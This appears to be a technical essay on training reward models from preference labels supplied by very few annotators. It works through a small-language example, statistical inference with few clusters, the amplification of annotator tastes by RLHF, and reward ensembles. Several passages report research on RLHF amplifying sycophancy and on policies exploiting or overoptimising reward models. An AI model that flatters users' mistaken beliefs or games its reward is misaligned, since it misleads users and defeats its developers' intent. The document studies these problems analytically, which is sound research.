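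An annotator's preference can also go unrecorded because the answers being compared never differ in the relevant way. If both answers in every pair use the polite "you", the labels contain no information about the boatbuilder's dislike of it. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction to discuss values, but generated the answers differently. PRISM's answers vary mostly in style and in whether the model engages with the question, while Community Alignment's vary more in content.

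Stable habits also appear in very small pools. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* examines a set of sentence pairs for which four annotators decided whether one sentence followed from the other. One annotator chose "neutral" more often and "entailment" less often than the other three, while another chose "contradiction" the most. They were judging the meaning of sentences rather than the quality of answers, but a model trained on only one of them would learn different boundaries between the categories than a model trained on another.

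### The same person on another day

Researchers can check how stable a preference label is by asking the same person to judge the same pair again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one of which drew on personal information about them. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of them (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% for pairs where they had first rated one answer much better and 58.6% where they had rated it slightly better.

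A rate of 68% is compatible with quite strong preferences. The boatbuilder picks the familiar answer 80% of the time. If each choice were independent, he or she would make the same choice twice on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs, even with no change of mood or opinion. The study cannot separate such changes from chance, because nobody repeated a pair on the same day. With only ten people and 75 pairs, the true rate could easily be 60% or 75%.

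Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, the second of which has 100 people's ratings of how harmful various prompts were. When the same person had scored two very similar items, they called the scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They found inconsistent scores in 136 of 683 cases in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%). For the median annotator, the rates were 56.4% in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms. PRISM's overall rate could be so much lower than its median if a few consistent people contributed a large share of the cases.

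The PluriHarms figure of 35.7% probably overstates the problem. It comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other. In the other three pairs, where both prompts meant the same thing, 29% of cases differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

One PRISM participant scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that such an exchange gives people nothing to have a preference about, so they make up a number. The researchers found 44 cases in which identical content received clearly different scores, but they selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the cases do not show how often people change their minds. Scores can also drift without affecting choices. A person who gives everything lower scores on Friday than on Monday might still choose the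 same answer from a pair on both days.

Averaging may not remove this inconsistency. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half, and removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency pushes the labels in one direction. The scale may explain part of the link between consistency and higher ratings, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model, and Stiennon and colleagues' experience with low-agreement annotators gives some reason to doubt that it would.

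Demographic and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a project could not screen for it with a questionnaire. Asking annotators to label some items again is a more direct check, but it cannot detect someone who consistently misunderstands the task, for example by always taking "helpful" to mean "comforting".

### Can working conditions shift a whole pool?

Temporary states matter more if they affect many annotators in the same way. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesise that annotators who work under prolonged stress may come to favour answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support, but they have not measured this in preference annotators. Their evidence of stress comes mainly from content moderation, where workers view violent or abusive material.

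They do calculate how such an effect would change a reward model. Suppose annotators give 20% of the labels under stress, and stress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. If they would otherwise choose it half the time, they choose it in 53% of comparisons overall, and the fitted reward difference rises from 0 to 0.12. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove the shift.

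In a large pool, some annotators will usually be working under better conditions, but if a single annotator labels a whole dataset during a stressful month, all the labels shift. With the same 15-point effect, the annotator would choose the comforting answer 65% of the time, and the reward difference would be 0.62.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that a test set from the same affected annotators cannot reveal the problem, because it contains the same shift. They plan a pilot study that would give 200 prompts to three versions of Tulu 3, an open language model, and measure the emotional style of the answers. The pilot would test their measuring method, but it could not show that annotators' stress had caused any differences. To show that, they would need records of individual annotators' work over time, or an experiment that varied the working conditions.

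Stiennon and colleagues used a simpler check for gradual change. Most batches of work included comparisons between human-written summaries and those of one fixed model, and how often annotators preferred one to the other stayed roughly constant. A small project could do the same with little extra work. The check covers only the kind of comparison it repeats, so checking for changes in judgments about tone would require pairs that differ in tone.

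### Three speakers, or one

A project with three annotators can run versions of most of these tests, but the results are harder to interpret. The table applies them to the teacher, the nurse and the boatbuilder, who compare formal and familiar answers. It assumes each choice is independent and nobody's state changes from day to day. The last column shows how often a reward model trained on the other two would predict each person's choices.

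| Annotator | Agrees with own earlier label | Agrees with the other two, on average | Accuracy of a model trained on the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 82% | 42% | 10% |
| Nurse | 52% | 51% | 60% |
| Boatbuilder | 68% | 35% | 20% |

The nurse guesses on three pairs out of four but agrees most with the other annotators, while the boatbuilder labels carefully and agrees least. A project that dropped the annotator with the lowest agreement would lose the boatbuilder, its only speaker of the island variety, and keep the nurse. Asking annotators to label the same pairs twice is a better test of reliability, because the nurse's second choice matches the first only slightly more often than chance.

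The held-out-annotator test gives three very different results, and their average of 30% is not representative of any of them. Good performance on an unseen person also doesn't show that the annotators share a taste. A model trained on the teacher and the boatbuilder, who want opposite things, predicts 55% of their own choices and 60% of the nurse's. Real datasets also contain many pairs on which all three would agree, such as a correct answer against a nonsensical one. These pairs would raise every figure in the table except, perhaps, the nurse's agreement with the others, and could make the overall score respectable despite the disagreement about formality.

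InstructGPT's gap of 2.8 points is therefore not a reasonable estimate for a pool of three annotators. Geva and colleagues found losses of 12 to 23 points on OpenBookQA, which is more like a small language's dataset because it is small and a few people dominate it. But its annotators wrote questions, so those figures do not apply directly to preference labels either. A small project can still use both studies' method of keeping some people's labels entirely out of training.

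To test a reward model on held-out annotators, the project must record who gave each label. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) calls on developers to release individual annotators' preferences, and notes that an update to HelpSteer2 added individual scores. Individual scores are enough to show disagreement on an answer, but the test also needs a stable code for each annotator so that the developer can remove all of that person's labels together.

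With a single annotator, a held-out-annotator test is impossible. The annotator can still label some pairs twice, which helps to separate lasting preferences from temporary state and chance. But the labels depend only on the sum of the community value m and the annotator's personal departure b. If the teacher is the only annotator, a community value of 0.27 with a departure of 1.93 predicts the same choices as a community value of 2.20 with no departure. A reward model could therefore predict the teacher's choices as well as possible and still be wrong for most speakers, and no test on the teacher's labels would reveal the error.

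## How much information do many labels from few people carry?

Adding a second and a third annotator helps because averaging across people partly cancels out their idiosyncrasies. How well these cancel depends on the number of people and hardly at all on how many labels each person gives.

### The variance of an average over people

Suppose each speaker has a preference weight for formality, which is how much more reward that speaker gives a formal answer than a familiar one. The weights have community mean μ and between-annotator variance τ². A project picks J speakers at random, and each labels m preference pairs. Annotator j's weight is μ + bⱼ, where bⱼ is that annotator's idiosyncrasy.

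The project can only estimate this weight from m labels. If one label gives an estimate with variance σ² (a number unrelated to the logistic function σ), m labels give one with variance σ²/m. The chance error and the idiosyncrasy are independent, so one person's estimate misses μ with variance τ² + σ²/m. Averaging over J people divides that by J:

Var(estimated mean) = τ²/J + σ²/(Jm)

The second term shrinks as the total number of labels, Jm, grows. The first depends only on the number of people, so more labels from the same people cannot reduce the variance below τ²/J.

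The Bradley–Terry model gives a value for σ². In Liu and colleagues' formula, a comparison between answers that differ by one unit of formality carries information p(1 − p) about the weight, where p is the chance of picking the more formal answer. Near even odds, the information is about 1/4, so the variance, which is its inverse, is about 4. One-sided choices are less informative, and when p is 90% the variance is about 11.

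In a community with μ = 0.3, the average speaker picks the formal answer 57% of the time. If τ = 0.5 and the weights are normally distributed, about two-thirds of speakers pick it between 45% and 69% of the time, and 27% of speakers lean towards the familiar answer. These differences are much smaller than those between the teacher and the boatbuilder. The table shows what 6,000 labels achieve in this community when σ² = 4.

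| Annotators | Labels each | Standard error | Effective sample size | Chance of the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | 0.50 | 17 | 27% |
| 3 | 2,000 | 0.29 | 51 | 15% |
| 10 | 600 | 0.16 | 166 | 3% |
| 40 | 150 | 0.083 | 614 | 0.02% |

Treating all 6,000 labels as independent gives a standard error of √(4/6,000), or 0.026, in every row. With three annotators, the true standard error is 0.290, about 11 times larger. It would fall only to 0.289 if each annotator gave 20,000 labels instead of 2,000. If the estimate has the wrong sign, the reward model favours the familiar answer even though the community, on average, prefers the formal one.

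Developers normally fit one reward model to the pooled labels instead of averaging separate estimates. In this example, pooling gives about 0.29, close to the 0.30 from averaging. The gap is larger when people differ more. The teacher's, nurse's and boatbuilder's fitted differences average 0.41, while their pooled labels give 0.27.

### The design effect

The same result follows from the correlation between labels. Treat each label as a separate estimate of μ with variance τ² + σ². Two labels from the same person share that person's idiosyncrasy, so their covariance is τ², while labels from different people have none. The correlation between two labels from one person, the intraclass correlation, is therefore

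ρ = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The variance of the sum of one person's m labels is the total of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, which equals m(τ² + σ²) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, the number by which repeated labelling multiplies the variance. Economists call it the Moulton factor (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022, *Cluster-Robust Inference*).

A correlation that looks negligible can matter a great deal when each person labels thousands of pairs. In the example, ρ is 0.25/4.25, or 0.059. With 2,000 labels per person, the design effect is about 119, and dividing 6,000 labels by 119 gives the effective sample size of 51. With 150 labels per person, the design effect is 9.8.

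For estimating the community's average, one person's labels cannot have an effective sample size above 1/ρ, which is 17 here, no matter how many labels that person gives. The first 16 labels supply half of this, and the first 100 supply 86%. But almost every label counts as evidence of what the three annotators themselves prefer.

Uneven contributions lower the effective number of people. In a pooled average, the variance cannot fall below τ² times the sum of the squares of each person's share of the labels. In the earlier case of 15 volunteers, where one supplies 59% of the data and the others split the rest equally, the squared shares add up to 0.358, so the group is equivalent to about 2.8 equally active people.

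### Estimating the error from the labels

In a real project, τ is unknown and the error has to be estimated from the labels. The usual formula for a Bradley–Terry model uses the number of comparisons but does not account for who made them. For three annotators and an estimate of 0.3, it gives a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.35. Intervals of that width would contain the community's true weight only about 14% of the time with three annotators and 46% with 40. Liu and colleagues describe valid inference as a largely open problem when annotators differ and comparisons are chosen adaptively.

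Economists have worked on a similar problem for decades, because pupils in one classroom or workers in one state also resemble each other. They call such groups clusters. In preference data, each annotator's labels form a cluster.

A clustered standard error is calculated from the residuals. If the model gives the formal answer a 57% chance, the residual is 0.43 when the annotator picks that answer and −0.57 otherwise. The calculation sums each annotator's residuals, squares each sum and adds the squares. The residuals mostly cancel for an annotator who differs from the model only by chance, but they add up to a large positive total, and so a large square, for one who likes formality more than the model predicts. The standard error therefore accounts for stable tastes without requiring a value for τ.

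Fitting the model forces the residuals to sum to zero across the dataset. With one annotator, that annotator's residuals therefore sum to zero, and the clustered standard error is zero too. With two, the annotators' sums are equal and opposite, so the spread must be estimated from one number. With three, the basic formula underestimates the variance by a third on average. Multiplying by J/(J − 1), where J is the number of annotators, corrects the average, but the estimate still varies widely. If weights are normally distributed, the corrected standard error is less than half the true one in 22% of projects with three annotators.

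A feature that only one annotator has causes a worse failure. If the developer adds a separate term for the island variety and the boatbuilder is the only annotator who speaks it, the model can match the boatbuilder's overall rate exactly, so the boatbuilder's residuals add up to zero. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that in the equivalent case in economics, where a policy affects only one cluster, the standard error can easily be too small by a factor of five or more.

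### Resampling whole annotators

Another method, the bootstrap, simulates recruiting a new pool of annotators. The developer draws J annotators at random from the existing J, allowing repeats, and refits the model on all of their labels. The spread of the results over many repetitions estimates the error. Drawing individual labels instead would repeat the mistake of treating each person's labels as independent.

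Resampling three annotators with replacement gives only ten possible combinations. Each annotator fills all three places in one of the 27 equally likely draws, or 3.7% of the time. This is more than the 2.5% cut from each tail, so the usual 95% interval runs from the lowest annotator's weight to the highest. It misses the community's median whenever all the annotators fall on the same side of it. With randomly chosen annotators, this happens 25% of the time for three people and 50% for two, even with unlimited labels from each.

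The boatbuilder is absent from 8 of the 27 draws, so those draws have no data on the island term. *Testing the Significance of the Difference-in-Differences Coefficient via Doubly Randomised Inference* (2025) cites a warning by the econometrician Hansen that discarding such draws can bias the variance estimate.

The wild cluster bootstrap keeps every cluster in every draw, so no person is left out. For each cluster, it randomly either keeps the signs of all the residuals or flips them all. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008) noted in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors* that standard tests can produce too many false positives with five to thirty clusters. They evaluated bootstrap methods of this kind and presented evidence that the wild version was reliable with as few as five clusters.

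Webb (2014) disputed this in *Reworking Wild Bootstrap Based Inference for Clustered Errors*. Five clusters have 32 patterns of signs, but each pattern and its opposite give equally extreme results, which leaves 16 distinct values. The smallest step in the p-value is therefore 1/16, or 0.0625, so no result can be clearly significant at the 5% level. With three clusters, there are four distinct values and the steps are 0.25.

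Webb proposed multiplying the residuals by one of six numbers instead of 1 or −1, which gives 3,888 distinct values with five clusters. He tested the methods on simulated data with no real effect, where a test at the 5% level should reject 5% of the time. With five clusters, a test that ignored clustering rejected 47% of the time. Tests using clustered standard errors rejected 21% of the time with the normal distribution and 9.7% with the more conservative t distribution. The six-number bootstrap rejected 7.0% of the time.

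In his real example, he tested whether tax credits had changed the share of young people with university degrees, using the four Atlantic provinces of Canada as clusters. The p-value was 0.028 with clustered standard errors and the t distribution. With the two-number bootstrap, it could only be placed between 0 and 0.125, and with the six-number version it was about 0.042. A project with four annotators could likewise reach different conclusions from the same labels depending on the method it chose. The wild bootstrap was designed for linear regression, and MacKinnon and colleagues report that little is known about how bootstraps for non-linear models such as Bradley–Terry behave with clustered data.

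### Leaving one annotator out

The jackknife fits the model J times, each time without one annotator, and calculates a standard error from how far the estimate moves. For the average of the teacher's, nurse's and boatbuilder's weights, the results are easy to inspect:

| Annotators included | Average weight for formality |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.41 |
| Without the teacher | −0.49 |
| Without the nurse | 0.41 |
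| Without the boatbuilder | 1.30 |

Removing the teacher reverses the sign, which a developer would want to know regardless of the standard error. The standard error is √(2/3 × the sum of the squared movements), or 1.03.

In *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference*, MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2023) found that jackknife methods can be much more reliable than older ones when clusters are few or very unequal in size. Hansen has proposed the jackknife as a default for a common type of linear regression because its variance estimate is never too small on average. But for a simple average over people who give equal numbers of labels, the jackknife standard error exactly equals the corrected clustered one, and with three annotators both depend on three weights.

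When the standard jackknife leaves out the only speaker of the island variety, it cannot estimate the island term. MacKinnon and colleagues advise that the original estimate should probably not be believed in that case. Hansen's version uses a form of matrix inversion that always returns a result, and here it sets the missing term to zero. The standard error is then roughly as large as the estimate or larger, so readers at least have a warning that the estimate is unreliable.

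### The cost of two degrees of freedom

The interval must be wide enough to allow for a poorly estimated standard error. If the weights are normally distributed and everyone gives the same number of labels, the correct multiplier comes from Student's t distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom. It is about 1.96 in a large sample. Purdue University's *Critical Values for Student's t-Distribution* lists the larger values needed for small samples. The intervals below apply these values to the running example of 6,000 labels, assuming that the estimate is 0.3 and that the project estimates the standard error exactly right.

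| Annotators | Degrees of freedom | Multiplier | 95% interval for the community's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 12.706 | −4.20 to 4.80 |
| 3 | 2 | 4.303 | −0.95 to 1.55 |
| 4 | 3 | 3.182 | −0.50 to 1.10 |
| 5 | 4 | 2.776 | −0.32 to 0.92 |
| 10 | 9 | 2.262 | −0.06 to 0.66 |

With three annotators, the average speaker could pick the formal answer between 28% and 82% of the time. Only about one in ten projects of this kind would get an interval that excludes zero, even though the community does have a preference. Using a multiplier of 1.96 instead would make the interval less than half as wide, but it would contain the true weight only 81% of the time. For the teacher, nurse and boatbuilder, the correct interval runs from −4.05 to 4.86, which corresponds to picking the formal answer between 2% and 99% of the time, so it shows little more than that the three disagree.

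Even these intervals can be too narrow, because tastes may not follow a normal curve. Suppose that one speaker in ten uses the island variety and strongly dislikes the polite "you". Three randomly chosen annotators will include no such speaker 73% of the time. They may then agree closely and produce a narrow interval that doesn't reflect those speakers' preferences.

All of these methods also assume that clusters are independent, and annotators often aren't. If a project finds its annotators through one university department, or one company trains them all, the appropriate cluster may be the department or the company. A single cluster gives no way to measure variation between clusters, so the standard error can reflect only how much people from that source differ. MacKinnon and colleagues report that standard methods can be fairly reliable with 20 similar clusters and unreliable with 200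 or more dissimilar ones, so no particular number of clusters guarantees reliable results. In one simulation they cite, which had 201 clusters and half the data in one of them, tests that should have rejected a true null hypothesis 5% of the time did so nearly 50% of the time. Volunteer projects with one very active contributor come close to this case.

### Tracking raters across items

In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured how keeping track of who gave which rating affects statistical tests on AI systems. They studied how many labels an evaluation needs to show that one model matches human judgments better than another, and did not train any reward models.

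The researchers used three datasets of human ratings. In DICES, 123 people each judged the safety of the same 350 conversations. D3code contains 4,554 items that 4,309 people from 21 countries rated for offensiveness. In the third dataset, 17,280 people rated 107,620 social media comments for toxicity in batches of 20, with the same raters judging every comment in a batch.

The team repeatedly drew artificial samples from each dataset, using some as the human standard and others as the output of two imaginary models. The better model's answers were another draw of human ratings. The worse model's answers were drawn the same way, but a fraction were then changed at random. Since the better model is better by construction, a test with enough data should detect the difference.

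The three resampling schemes draw raters differently. The first draws one set of people and uses them for every item, so a strict rater is strict throughout the sample. The second redraws raters for each item, so it doesn't keep track of individuals. The third draws whole batches, then items and raters within them, to suit the toxicity data. The table compares the schemes that keep track of individuals with the one that doesn't. "Accuracy" compares majority verdicts, and "mean error" compares the full spread of ratings.

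| Dataset and measure | Answers changed in the worse model | Labels needed without tracking | Labels needed with tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, accuracy | 30% | 5,000 (p = 0.019) | 5,000 (p = 0.045) |
| DICES, accuracy | 20% | 25,000 | More than 50,000 |
| DICES, mean error | 20% | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Toxicity, accuracy | 30% | 500 | 2,500 |
| Toxicity, mean error | 30% | 500 | 1,000 |

Tracking raters raised the p-values or the required budget in every row. The ratios are uncertain because the team tested only nine budgets. For toxicity accuracy, the untracked test failed at 250 labels and succeeded at 500, while the tracked one failed at 1,000 and succeeded at 2,500, so the true increase could be from twofold to tenfold. The figures use the number of raters per item that gave the lowest p-value, so a project that had to choose that number in advance might need more labels. For D3code,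 the team ran only the untracked scheme, so there is no comparison.

The best number of raters per item also rose. With mean error as the metric and 30% of answers changed, it went from 40 to 100 in DICES and from 9 to 20 in the toxicity data. Pandita and colleagues recommend that dataset creators seriously consider having more people rate each item.

They also repeated the experiment with only five of the DICES raters, which is closer to a small language's situation. But they still drew up to 100 raters per item from those five, with repeats, so each sample contained at most five different people and couldn't show how far those five differ from everyone else. The team acknowledges that oversampling a limited pool is a poor substitute for recruiting more people. The study supports the claim that ignoring raters' identities makes results look too certain, but its budgets do not show how many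 annotators a reward model needs.

### When a few people are enough

The floor of τ²/J matters only if τ is large. If τ is 0.05 instead of 0.5, speakers hardly differ, and 6,000 labels from three people give a standard error of 0.039. Collecting the same number of labels from 40 people would reduce it only to 0.027. The effective sample size for the three is about 2,670. Three annotators would be a sensible choice in this case, but a project first needs some evidence that τ is small, which is hard to get from three people.

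A preference can also be so strong that individual differences do not change its direction. If speakers on average prefer correct spelling with a weight of 3, and τ is 0.5, someone who prefers misspelled answers would be more than six standard deviations from the mean, so one careful annotator would almost certainly get the direction right. Many judgements of grammaticality may be like this, but the choice between polite and familiar forms often is not. A dataset therefore has a separate effective sample size for each feature the reward model learns.

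Extra labels from the same people still help if they cover more prompts. The preference for formality may vary between a question about school fees and one about a fishing trip. If it varies with a standard deviation of 0.5, using 20 prompts adds 0.25/20 to the variance, equivalent to a standard error of 0.11 on its own. With 2,000 prompts, this falls to 0.011. New prompts also contain words, topics and kinds of mistake that are new to the reward model, and it can learn a lot from three annotators about the ones speakers agree on.

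## What happens when a language model is trained on such a reward?

If annotators slightly prefer one style, the policy trained on their labels can end up using that style almost every time. The training objective favours the higher-scoring answer, and nothing in it keeps the policy's use of a style in proportion to how often annotators chose it.

### From 62% to 99%

Suppose that a community is evenly balanced between formal and familiar address, so its true reward difference is 0, but its few annotators pick the formal answer 62% of the time. The reward model learns a difference of 0.5. In the exact solution for the best policy, given earlier, the rescaling cancels when one answer's probability is divided by the other's, which leaves the odds:

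odds of formal (policy) = odds of formal (starting model) × exp(0.5/λ)

With λ at 0.1, the multiplier is e⁵, or about 148. If the starting model uses each form half the time, its odds of using formal address are 1 to 1. The policy's odds are then about 148 to 1, so it uses formal address 99.3% of the time.

| λ | Odds multiplied by | Formal address, if the starting model uses it 50% of the time | Formal address, if the starting model uses it 5% of the time |
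|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 62% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 73% | 13% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 92% | 39% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 99.3% | 89% |
| 0.05 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 99.9% |

When λ is 0.1, users who prefer the familiar form get it in fewer than one answer in a hundred. The community's average reward doesn't fall, because every mix of the two forms has the same average when the true difference is 0. A survey of average satisfaction could therefore miss the change.

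The average does fall if the community prefers the answer that the reward model scores lower. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) compares a policy trained on a perfect reward with one trained on a flawed reward, and shows that the gap between them depends on the exponential of the reward error divided by λ. If the difference between two answers is −0.3 in the community's true reward and 0.5 in the reward model, the flawed policy loses 0.06 units of true reward when λ is 1 and 0.28 when λ is 0.1. The loss cannot exceed 0.3, the true difference between the answers, so lowering λ further adds little.

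Errors of this size are common with few annotators. In the earlier example with τ at 0.5 and 6,000 labels, suppose the community's true weight for formality is 0. With λ at 0.1, a policy that starts by using each form half the time ends up using one of them at least 90% of the time whenever the estimated weight is more than 0.22 from zero. This happens in 66% of projects with one annotator, 45% with three and 1% with 40.

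The result also depends on the starting model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) applies the same mathematics to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs. The change in how often a model shows a behaviour is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is how often the starting model shows it, so training cannot amplify a behaviour the starting model never shows. But a low p gives little protection when λ is small (see the last column of the table).

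### What the formula leaves out

The effect of a λ of 0.1 depends on the scale of the rewards, because λ and the rewards affect the policy only through their ratio. If a developer halves all the rewards to bring them to a standard scale but leaves λ at 0.1, the difference of 0.5 becomes 0.25, and the policy uses formal address 92% of the time instead of 99.3%.

Real training also stops short of the optimum. Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated the highest reward a policy could reach at each distance from its starting model, for one summarisation task and one safe-answering task. Policies trained with DPO and two common reinforcement-learning algorithms earned well below that maximum. Developers also tend to stop training after a fixed number of steps. A real policy may therefore use formal address less often than the formula predicts. Low reward does not guarantee this, however, because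 a policy can move far from its starting model, including in style, without gaining much reward.

Best-of-N sampling, a common use of a reward model, has no λ. The language model writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. If half of all answers are formal and formal answers always score slightly higher than informal ones, the best of eight is formal 99.6% of the time. A reward gap of 0.01 has the same effect as a gap of 0.5, because the procedure uses only the ranking.

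Answers differ in more than formality, and this can reverse the effect. Shapira and colleagues point out that the result of strong optimisation depends on the best answers of each kind rather than the average ones. Suppose every formal answer scores 0.5, while 99% of familiar answers score 0 and the remaining 1% are so witty that they score 1.2. With λ at 1, the policy uses formal address 62% of the time. With λ at 0.1, it mostly writes the witty answers, and formal address falls to 8%. When optimisation is strong, it is therefore hard to predict the direction of a policy's habits from annotators' average preferences.

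### Amplified habits in experiments

Trained models show habits far stronger than the preferences in their data. In *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), a team at Google trained an assistant on human preferences for helpful answers. About 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, with roughly the same share among preferred and rejected answers. After training, around half of the assistant's answers were lists. In a summarising task, annotators slightly preferred longer summaries and ones that copied from the source. The trained model's summaries doubled in length and copied much more.

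The lists are more worrying for a small project because a simple check of the labels would not have predicted them. The reward models had somehow learned to associate lists with quality, and the policy produced far more lists than the labels justified.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether a reward model's bias toward or against agreement predicts how a language model's sycophancy changes. They wrote prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer, collected 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing replies scored higher on average on 30% to 40% of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N sampling made the model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others.

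They also conjecture, without testing it, that sycophancy is worse when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answers, because people may favour answers that match their own beliefs. A language with only one annotator may have nobody else to do the judging.

Models also show near-fixed habits in tasks that call for no preference. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models asked to choose evenly at random gave the same option more than 94% of the time. A comparison with base models, which have not gone through the later training stages, suggests that those stages are responsible. It does not show how much of the effect comes from training on preferences and how much from imitating example answers.

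### Reward ensembles and their blind spot

A common defence against a faulty reward model is to train several and combine their scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining them:

- the mean of the scores
- the lowest score, so that one sceptical model is enough to hold an answer back
- the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance of the scores

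The second and third methods are pessimistic, because they lower an answer's reward when the models' scores for it differ. Coste and colleagues replaced human annotators with a large reward model, whose scores served as the known "true" reward. They trained ensembles of five smaller reward models on preference labels from this model, and reversed 25% of the labels at random to imitate human disagreement. In best-of-N sampling with these noisy labels, ensembles raised the final true reward by up to about 75% over single reward models, and with the pessimistic methods the true reward never fell as N grew. In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic methods also needed a small KL penalty to prevent a fall.

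Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and were less optimistic. Ensembles helped most when their members started from separately pretrained language models. In summarization, a model trained with such an ensemble beat the starting model 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for single reward models. But the lists, long summaries and copying persisted, because every member of the ensemble rewarded them.

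The same thing happens with an annotator's taste. If a developer trains five reward models on the teacher's 10,000 labels, all five will put the difference between formal and familiar address near 2.20. The variance is almost zero, so the penalty is too, and the lowest score is hardly lower than the mean. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove more generally that as an ensemble grows, its policy approaches the one for the members' average reward, including any bias they share. The random errors in the experiment by Coste and colleagues were easier to deal with because they had no consistent direction.

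Later methods estimate uncertainty differently, but they are not designed to detect this problem either. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability distribution, and *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) adapts the lowest-score rule to DPO. Both can account only for their reward models' own uncertainty, and models trained on the teacher's labels would have very little uncertainty about formality. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises answers unlike those of the fine-tuned model, but formal answers are ordinary, so it would not penalise them.

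*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) finds that keeping a model closer to its starting version as a precaution during training on a fixed dataset can make it exploit the reward model more when it is later trained on new answers.

An ensemble with one model per annotator would at least show where annotators disagree. The table shows each model's scores for the formal and familiar answers and for a third answer that avoids "you". The example assumes that all three annotators find the third answer average. Each model's scores for the first two answers add up to zero, which puts the three models on a common scale.

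| Answer | Teacher's model | Nurse's model | Boatbuilder's model | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 1.10 | 0.20 | −0.69 | 0.20 | −0.69 | −0.06 |
| Familiar | −1.10 | −0.20 | 0.69 | −0.20 | −1.10 | −0.47 |
| Avoids "you" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formal answer scores highest under the mean, while the answer that avoids "you" scores highest under both pessimistic methods. Without that third answer, pessimism would change little, because the formal and familiar answers have the same variance and the penalty leaves the gap between them at 0.41. Pessimism also needs more than one annotator, and it cannot detect a taste they all share.

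### Icelandic court rulings

*Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (Harðarson, Loftsson and Ólafsson, 2025) is an example of preference training in a small language. Researchers at Reykjavik University trained two models to summarise supreme court rulings. GPT-SW3, with 1.3 billion parameters, had been pretrained on Nordic languages, and Llama2, with 7 billion, mostly on English. The researchers first trained both on 2,013 rulings with summaries by lawyers. They then applied DPO to both models, but RLHF only to GPT-SW3 because of RLHF's cost.

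An attorney with more than five years' experience ranked the five resulting models on 25 rulings and scored their Icelandic and legal accuracy from 1 to 5. Two other legal experts ranked the models on five of the rulings. All three judged finished summaries, and the paper does not report who labelled the preference pairs used in training. It therefore provides evidence about evaluation by very few people, but not about how their preferences affect a reward model.

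The researchers also calculated ROUGE, an automatic score that measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with the human one.

| Model | ROUGE-1 | Attorney's average rank (1 is best) | Icelandic | Legal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-SW3, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.283 | 2.36 | 4.04 | 2.68 |
| GPT-SW3 with RLHF | 0.269 | 2.20 | 3.96 | 2.56 |
| GPT-SW3 with DPO | 0.338 | 3.68 | 3.24 | 1.96 |
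| Llama2, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.306 | 3.52 | 2.92 | 2.04 |
| Llama2 with DPO | 0.314 | 3.24 | 2.88 | 2.52 |

Preference training improved legal accuracy only for Llama2, although the paper's abstract reports the improvement as a general result. GPT-SW3 became less accurate with either method, and neither model's Icelandic improved. Lawyers' summaries scored 4.96 for Icelandic and 4.80 for accuracy, and the accuracy score was far above any model's.

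The automatic and human scores differed most for GPT-SW3 with DPO, which had the highest ROUGE score and the attorney's worst average rank. It was the only model to get full marks for accuracy on some summaries, but it often scored 1 or 2. Harðarson and colleagues suspect overfitting.

The experts disagreed about how bad that model was. On the five shared rulings, the attorney again ranked it last, at 4.2 on average, while the other two experts gave it 3.2 and put Llama2 with ordinary fine-tuning last. The attorney's slight preference for RLHF over ordinary fine-tuning is just as uncertain, because on those five rulings all the experts, including the attorney, preferred ordinary fine-tuning on average.

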